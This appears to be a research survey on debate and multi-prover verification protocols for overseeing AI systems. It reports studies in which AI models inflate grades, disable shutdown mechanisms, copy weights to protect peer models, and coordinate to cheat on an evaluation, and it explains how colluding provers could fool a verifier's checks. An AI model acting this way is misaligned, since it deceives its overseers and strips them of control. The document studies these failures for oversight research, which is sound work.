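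| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that it isn't. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 splits. A prover who is off by one loses almost nothing under Azar and Micali's payment for counting, but he loses everything in a debate if his opponent can count well enough to point to a half with the wrong count each time.

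Irving and colleagues say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as something to test in each setting.

One classical prover can also settle PSPACE, but the classical proof rewrites the problem as a polynomial, so the verifier needs an exact description of what it is checking. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so a verifier has to treat it as a black box, asking people questions and using their answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that use black boxes. Debate between two AI systems still works for them, because the judge only has to answer the last, simplest question in the dispute.

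### Cross-examining copies of a debater

Barnes and Christiano (2020) added cross-examination, which, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, extends debate to all of NEXP. This doesn't contradict the theorem that limits rivals to EXP, because that theorem assumes perfect memory, whereas in cross-examination a debater can question a copy of his opponent that doesn't know what the other copies have heard.

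For example, Alice claims that three colours are enough for a map with 2ⁿ countries. Bob picks a border and asks one copy of Alice for the colour on one side and another copy for the colour on the other. If Alice knows a valid colouring, all her copies can use it, and Bob will never get the same colour twice. If no valid colouring exists, then some border must have the same most likely answer on both sides. Each copy gives that answer with probability at least 1/3, so if Bob picks that border and the copies make their random choices independently, their colours match with probability at least 1/9. If he repeats the test there 50 times with fresh copies, the chance that he never sees a match is less than 1%.

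Alice's copies are in effect a team. They share a goal and can't talk to each other, so the verifier gets a fixed table of answers, as it would from a team. But here Bob can find the bad border, so the verifier doesn't need polynomials to spread the error over the whole table, as it would with a team alone. Forgetting is a more natural assumption for AI systems than for people or companies, since a developer can start a fresh copy for each question.

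### How much the judge has to read

A rival can also save the judge a lot of reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the input and the debate a judge has to look at. Suppose a circuit with g gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose claimed output doesn't follow from its two input bits. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two input bits, which is about log₂ g + 3 bits in total.

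A circuit of about a million gates can compute whether an odd number of a million bits are 1. The judge can therefore settle this question by reading 23 bits, which would be far too few without an honest rival to guide the judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that judges who read a number of bits proportional to log n can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which are those solvable with polynomial memory and a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the input. If every bit of the input matters, a judge must read at least log₂ n bits. This measure doesn't include the debaters' time, and Alice still has to write down a million outputs.

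### When the honest debater can't find the lie

All these results allow the debaters unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, a debater may know that his opponent is lying but be unable to say where. Barnes (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of the number. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify a false one he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Alice can therefore win the debate even though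 both debaters could quickly have found the correct answer.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. For a long legal contract, for example, one system might defend every passage in writing while the other points to a passage that is wrong, so a person has to read only that passage. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. But the honest debater must be able to produce the full argument, which could be very long for a complex question.

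Prover-estimator debate lets Alice break up her argument as she goes. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can only guess, so she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob's estimate is off by 1/10. If she breaks that claim up in the same way, his next estimate will probably be off by only 1/100. Alice's reward is proportional to the error, so she earns very little. In general, with somewhat more computing than Alice uses, Bob can make estimates that she can exploit only by a small amount.

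The drawback is that Alice can't rely on delicate arguments, even correct ones. Her argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the individual claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each claim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10. If it requires a majority of studies to support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is only 4. A mistake in this definition caused an error in the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

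### Random checks instead of a clever rival

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a conclusion, and says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 studies support the conclusion, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one. If Alice instead says that only 50 studies support the conclusion, a single false claim could overturn her argument. Bob then shows that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses immediately.

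When Bob picks a claim, Alice may have to defend it by breaking it into further claims. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer over three levels. Checking every claim would take up to 99³ judgements, which is almost a million. An honest Alice always wins, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once. A false answer has less than a 1% chance of surviving 300 repetitions.

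In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate only guarantees that Alice is right about most questions, and Bob's best strategy may depend on hers. Li and colleagues also show that their protocol is close to the best possible. If human judgement is treated as a black box, no protocol for such arguments can reliably find the error with many fewer than ρᵈ judgements, where d is the number of levels.

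Bob needs very little ability in this protocol, because he only calculates some probabilities and picks a claim at random. He never has to find out which studies are flawed. A trusted program could do his part for simple arguments, so the verifier might not need a rival.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single prover instead of two competing ones. They object that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Their proofs work for computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. In the simplest version, the verifier needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε, but this version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses a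 black box. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier would have to check them all.

A rival prover is most useful when a single error could overturn the argument, because he can point to an error that random checks would miss. But he has to find the error first, so neither a rival nor random checks will work against an obfuscated argument that depends on every claim in it.

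### Debaters who are still learning

Most theory of debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from the verdicts. In one example, a proposer and a responder repeatedly debate the same yes-or-no question, and the proposer can use either a strong argument or a weak one. The judge always answers correctly if he uses the strong argument, but gives whatever answer the responder supports if he uses the weak one.

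If the responder always agrees with the proposer, a false answer can persist forever. One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins, and never has a reason to change. Paying the responder only for winning may not prevent this, because he knows that a perfect proposer would beat him every round whatever he said. If he judges his strategy by that worst case, agreeing is as good as any other strategy. Lechner and colleagues suggest measuring him against the best he could have done in each round. He then always contradicts the proposer, who finds the right answer after at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

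They also give an example where opposed debaters can be wrong in half of the rounds, while debaters who share the goal of learning the answer are wrong at most once. For some problems, though, even debaters who cooperate may make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k if the judge errs k times, when they need only d with a perfect judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers directly, k wrong answers add little more than k mistakes in the long run.

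### What collusion costs

The payments to two competing provers always add up to the same total. If Alice gives a false answer and Bob doesn't challenge it, she gets 1 and he gets 0, the same total as in an honest debate. A pair that pools its winnings therefore loses nothing by lying. If honest debate costs each prover $5 in computing, the pair saves $10 by acting out a debate scripted in advance.

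A paid team, by contrast, loses at least the amount the utility gap guarantees. Separately paid provers who pool their pay may even earn more by lying, as they do in the colouring game.

Rivals who keep their own winnings are much harder to corrupt. Bob can win 1 by exposing Alice's lie, so she would have to pay him at least 1 to keep quiet, which is all she stands to win. Trading favours over many debates doesn't help both of them either, since one can win more only if the other wins less. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that remembering past debates wouldn't change how the debaters should play. These arguments assume that the debaters care only about winning. If both have some other reason to want the verifier to believe a false answer, the payments to the pair don't discourage them.

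Team members who can talk during the questioning amount to a single prover. Real rivals can protect themselves by ignoring what the other says, so talking does no harm unless it leads to a deal.

The table compares the three structures. Its results for the paid provers apply when a wrong answer costs at least a polynomial fraction of the budget.

| Structure | Pay | Contact allowed | Problems settled | Main assumption | Effect on total pay if the provers collude to lie |
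|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Fixed shares of one payment | Planning beforehand, none during questioning | P^\|\|NEXP | The provers choose the plan that earns the team the most | Falls by at least the amount the utility gap guarantees |
| Separately paid provers | One payment each | None during questioning, and no deals over pay | P^NEXP | Each prover maximizes his own pay and expects the others to choose the best equilibrium | May rise |
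| Rivals | One wins what the other loses | Any that doesn't lead to a deal | PSPACE if both see everything, EXP with private messages and perfect memory | The prover on the right side wants to win and can find the winning moves | None |

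## Do several AI systems behave like a team, like individuals or like rivals?

All three ways of paying several provers depend on assumptions about how the provers behave. Since 2025, researchers have run many language-model experiments relevant to these assumptions, though almost none were designed to test a rational proof.

### Keeping the provers apart

The circuit protocol for EXP depends heavily on isolating the provers from each other. In the example with a single AND gate, the team's best lie was for the first prover to misreport an input only when asked about that gate. This earned the team 8/9 instead of 1, because the second prover sometimes contradicted the first.

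Suppose the second prover learns the first one's answer. If the first prover falsely says that an input is 0, the second says so too. Every check succeeds, so lying earns 1, the same as honesty.

The provers need to communicate only one bit to do this. They can agree in advance which input to misreport, so the second prover just has to learn whether the verifier has asked the first about the AND gate. One bit is also enough in a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, if the team lies only about the last gate.

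In the simple protocol for NEXP, communication can make lying pay better than honesty. Provers who know each other's questions can make their replies fit, just as a single prover can name different colours for two neighbouring countries. If this always gets them through the classical proof, a false "yes" earns 1, while an honest "no" earns 1/2. If they manage to communicate in only a fraction ℓ of conversations, and otherwise pass one time in three, a false "yes" earns

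ℓ + (1 − ℓ)/3

on average. This is more than 1/2 whenever ℓ is above 1/4. By repeating the classical proof within each conversation, the verifier can raise the threshold to almost 1/2. It could raise it further by paying more for "no", but then a false "no" would cost the team less.

Chen and colleagues assume that no two provers can communicate, but someone who runs AI systems has to make sure of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied an incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated for days. They describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The agents had started out as individuals but behaved like a team. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments exchanged messages and helped one another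 cheat, and some ended their own runs for the benefit of the rest.

Those agents had tools and worked on long tasks. Copies of a model have far fewer ways to communicate if the verifier asks each one a single written question and gives them no tools or shared memory. The protocols with two provers and three rounds need little more than this, since each prover gets only one batch of questions.

### Agreeing on the same mistake

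Copies of one model fit the theory's assumption of shared planning well. They have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its input, so they start the questioning with the same plan without communicating beforehand, but they also make the same mistakes.

Some protocols can catch a mistake that all the provers share. The circuit protocol tests each gate's logic, and a false "yes" about a map usually fails the classical proof even if every prover believes it. But the verifier accepts a "no" about a map without proof, so if all the copies overlook a valid colouring, the team says "no" and collects 1/2, as it would for a true "no". The protocol with separate payments for a chain of questions also rewards the first prover for agreeing with the others, even if they all make the same mistake.

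Agreement between two provers is stronger evidence that an answer is right when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each prover answers 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions, and about one in 82 of their shared answers is wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every question, and one in ten of their shared answers is wrong.

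A verifier might use models from different companies in the hope that their mistakes will be independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how much such models differ. The raw rate at which two models are right together or wrong together can mislead, because two models that are each right 90% of the time should match in this way on 82% of questions by chance. The standard correction divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two models matched on 94% of questions, the score would be (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each answer.

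One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 models, without giving the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

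In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

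Most of those models are now out of date, but newer ones also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation, ten judges count as ten, and with perfect correlation, they count as one. These are some of the results for the same 400 pairs of responses. Frontier models are the most capable ones available, and open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.

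| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

At 92% accuracy, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the pairs. A correlation of 0.56 raises this to nearly 5%.

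Errors in the reference labels may explain part of the correlation, since three good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. When Hossain and colleagues altered up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation between open-weight judges hardly changed. But wrong labels would distort the results more for frontier judges, which make few mistakes of their own.

Mixing strong and weak models makes their mistakes more independent, but it doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. In the table, a vote by all eleven judges is less accurate than a vote by the three in the first row. On another 300 pairs, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

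Two other studies found large overlaps in mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges is equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

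At least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. On about 14% of the questions, some model had the right answer but the majority vote was wrong. A payment for agreement would penalize that model, whereas a refereed game would reward it for proving the others wrong. To earn that reward, the model would have to convince the judge, and some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses that the model couldn't have defended.

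### What a reward does to a model

A language model's reward in training is a number that the developer's software calculates from the model's output, not money that the model wants. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model can't save or spend the reward, and it usually gets no more rewards once training ends. Training may produce a model that acts as if it wanted the reward, but developers have to test whether it has, and the model may act differently in situations that the training didn't cover.

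A perfectly rational prover avoids a lie that costs him a trillionth of the budget because he can calculate the loss, but training discourages a lie only if the lie lowers rewards during training. If a team lies only about the last gate in a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, it fails a check at most about once in a trillion conversations, so a training run with a billion conversations would almost certainly never penalize the lie. In the simple protocol for NEXP, by contrast, a false "yes" fails at least two times in three, so a few dozen conversations would be enough to show that it pays less than "no". A developer therefore needs a large utility gap even if the provers would, in theory, respond to a tiny one.

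As of October 2026, no published work appears to have trained AI systems on an MRIP protocol. The closest is *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), which trained neural networks on several proof systems, including one in which two provers have the same goal and the verifier can check one against the other. But these provers are untrustworthy, as in classical proofs, because they do best when the verifier accepts every claim, true or false, whereas a paid team does best when the verifier gets the right answer. The verifier is also a neural network, and it learns how to question the provers from examples with known answers.

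In the main experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a program did what its description required. Each task had a correct program and another in which a model had planted a subtle bug. The provers were copies of GPT-4o, and the verifier was the weaker GPT-4o mini. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the models on earlier conversations in which the verifier had judged correctly.

Compared with a verifier trained alone, both the single prover and the pair with a shared goal raised accuracy by about 11%, more than the other protocols did. In theory, two provers can settle harder problems than one, but here the pair did better only in the worst cases, with fewer programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method, debate did particularly well on this measure, so the ranking may depend more on the training than on the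 protocols.

Hammond and Adam-Day also tried a simpler task, deciding whether two small networks of points have the same structure. The verifier learned to recognize valid cases almost perfectly with one prover, but didn't improve with two, whether they were partners or rivals. A simple way of questioning one prover solves this task, and Hammond and Adam-Day think this method is harder to learn with more provers. A second prover can therefore make a protocol harder to train, even if it makes the protocol more powerful in theory.

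When models share one reward, one of them may also stop contributing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a system in which one language model plays two roles. The planner breaks a maths problem into steps and monitors progress, and the solver does the calculations. Both get the same reward, which depends only on the final answer. To measure what each role contributed, the researchers made the model ignore one message and recorded how much the next message changed.

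Before training, the planner and the solver both contributed substantially. After training, the solver often sent blank messages or just copied or summarized what the planner had written. The system's score on a set of maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6, but the solver still contributed less than it had before training.

This resembles free-riding, but the solver doesn't save itself any effort, and it has the same weights as the planner. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each conversation by the number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one earn the same reward, each turn in the shorter one counts for twice as much. The formula therefore favours short conversations, which tend to be the ones where the solver adds nothing. Removing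 the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers also rewarded each step according to how much it influenced what came next, which is closer to separate payment than to fixed shares.

An all-or-nothing payment discourages free-riding in a company if the result needs everyone's work. It didn't do so here because the planner could often succeed alone. In an MRIP protocol, the verifier questions the second prover directly, so the team would usually lose its payment if that prover gave a blank reply. But provers could still learn to avoid the questions by always answering "no".

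*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding under a shared reward as one of five recurring failures in this kind of training. It also warns that if the verifier is a language model from the same family as the models in training, they can drift together until the verifier's rewards carry no information.

### Rivals in front of a weaker judge

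Researchers have tested rivals more directly, through debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and several AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technological development that most people know little about. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

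People chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Their accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. Groups did better than individuals, and the accuracy of a weighted vote rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate.

Debate helped people, but not enough to meet the standard of a refereed game, in which the prover on the right side must be able to win at least two times in three on every question. An average of 57.6% may include questions on which the wrong side usually wins, and repeating the debate on those would make the verifier more confident in the wrong answer.

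AI judges had more mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. In most settings, AI judges didn't gain nearly as much as people did, and using more of them didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the panel was made up of copies of one model, but gave up wrong answers more often when the panel combined different models.

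Carro and colleagues had to make the two debaters rivals by telling them to keep to opposing lines of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words. The study therefore shows how judges respond to opposing arguments, but not that a reward for winning would produce honest arguments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain why results vary. It uses coding and logic tasks whose answers a program can check. One model proposes an answer, another criticizes it, and a weaker model judges. The debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two combinations of models, the critic was no better than the judge, and the debate had no effect. These judges also did much less checking of their own after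 receiving a critique.

This is a problem for a verifier that relies on a rival to point out what to check. If the verifier accepts the rival's claim without checking it, it has two conflicting opinions and no better way to choose between them.

In these experiments, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic's job was much like that of the second prover in the colouring game, who names a bad border for the verifier to check. Longer debates may still help with arguments that have many steps, where the debaters need several rounds to find the disputed step.

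Training has also produced some early results. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and co-authors (2026) improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning by training debaters with a weaker AI judge, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They describe work by Kenton and co-authors (2026) as the first evidence that debate training can reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Kenton and co-authors compared debate training with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. Both results concern rivals, so we can't tell from them how well a paid team would learn.

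### Covering for one another

Separately paid provers and rivals have to be willing to expose each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and co-authors (2026), gives evidence that language models sometimes aren't. In some of its scenarios, one model had to grade another's work, which was so poor that an honest grade would lead to the other's shutdown. Nobody told the grading model to prevent this, but all eight models in the study protected others in some trials, for example by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the other model's weights to another server.

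AI models protected other models more often if the two had worked well together before. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for such a partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that the shutdown was unethical. All the models Kahn describes gave some protection even to partners that had been uncooperative.

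In the colouring game, the verifier gets a wrong answer if the second prover would rather protect the first than earn an extra dollar for reporting a bad colouring. But the experiments don't show how much reward a model would give up to protect another, since they didn't pay models to report poor work. They also involved the threat of a shutdown, while a prover in the colouring game loses only money.

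The researchers don't know why the models behaved this way. Kahn lists several possible explanations, including role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve other models. He also describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the study of peer preservation, told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't stress the goal's importance.

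*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern but not always the same rates. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran that model, so the 99.7% figure may no longer hold. Among Qwen models of five sizes, larger ones generally protected others less.

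The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The four models in this test protected people about as much as they protected AI systems, which counts against the idea that models specially favor one another. If they avoid causing serious harm to anyone, a verifier may get more honest reports by ensuring that a bad report never leads to a shutdown or a dismissal.

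Models can also let mistakes pass without intending to protect anyone. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares how a model rates an action in a fresh conversation with how it rates the same action shown as its own previous turn. Models rated code as more correct and less harmful when it appeared as their previous turn, especially if they had actually written it. Telling a model that the action was its own did not have this effect. The paper concludes that a failure can look like collusion even if no model is scheming.

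A verifier can reduce this bias by starting a fresh conversation for each check, but a fresh copy still misses the same kinds of mistakes. In the colouring game, a second prover that overlooks the bad border approves the colouring, just as a bribed one would. Paying more for a correct report can make a bribe too expensive, but it won't help a prover find a mistake it can't recognize.
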